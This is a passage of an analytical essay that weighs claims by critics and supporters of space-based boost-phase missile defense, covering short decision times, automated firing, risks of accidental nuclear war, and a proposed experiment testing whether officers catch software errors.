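Lamb writes that such short decision times "would require significant automation", which would increase the risk of serious mistakes in a crisis and of accidental nuclear war. Tracking and aiming clearly do require automation, because no person could do them fast enough. That doesn't mean software must also make the final decision to fire. The United States could give an officer more time to decide by buying more interceptors, though whether it would pay for them is a political question.

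His warning about accidental war is a plausible inference about how software, officers and foreign governments would behave. Patriot crews had more time than this in 2003 and still shot down friendly aircraft, and Chinese leaders might not believe that the destruction of their rocket was a mistake. But nobody has published an error rate for the software, and nobody knows how China would respond.

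Lamb also says that a boost-phase defense would reduce decision time in a crisis to a few tens of seconds. That is true of the decision to fire interceptors. Interceptors in orbit wouldn't by themselves shorten the president's time to decide on nuclear retaliation. That time could shrink if Russia or China, afraid that the interceptors would weaken their retaliation, kept more missiles ready to launch at short notice. This would be a serious danger, but it depends on Russian and Chinese decisions, which calculations of an interceptor's reach can't predict.

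Supporters also rely on inferences. Michael's claim that automatic fire in space carries little risk depends on the software having already identified the target correctly. Guetlein's dial is useful only if commanders recognize a growing threat in time to turn it.

An experiment could test part of this disagreement by having officers at a simulated console judge a mix of recorded launches and simulated attacks after 10, 20 or 30 seconds. If they caught many of the software's mistakes without missing real attacks, the extra interceptors might be worth buying. If they almost always agreed with the software, human approval would add delay and very little protection. The published studies of boost-phase defense don't include such a test.
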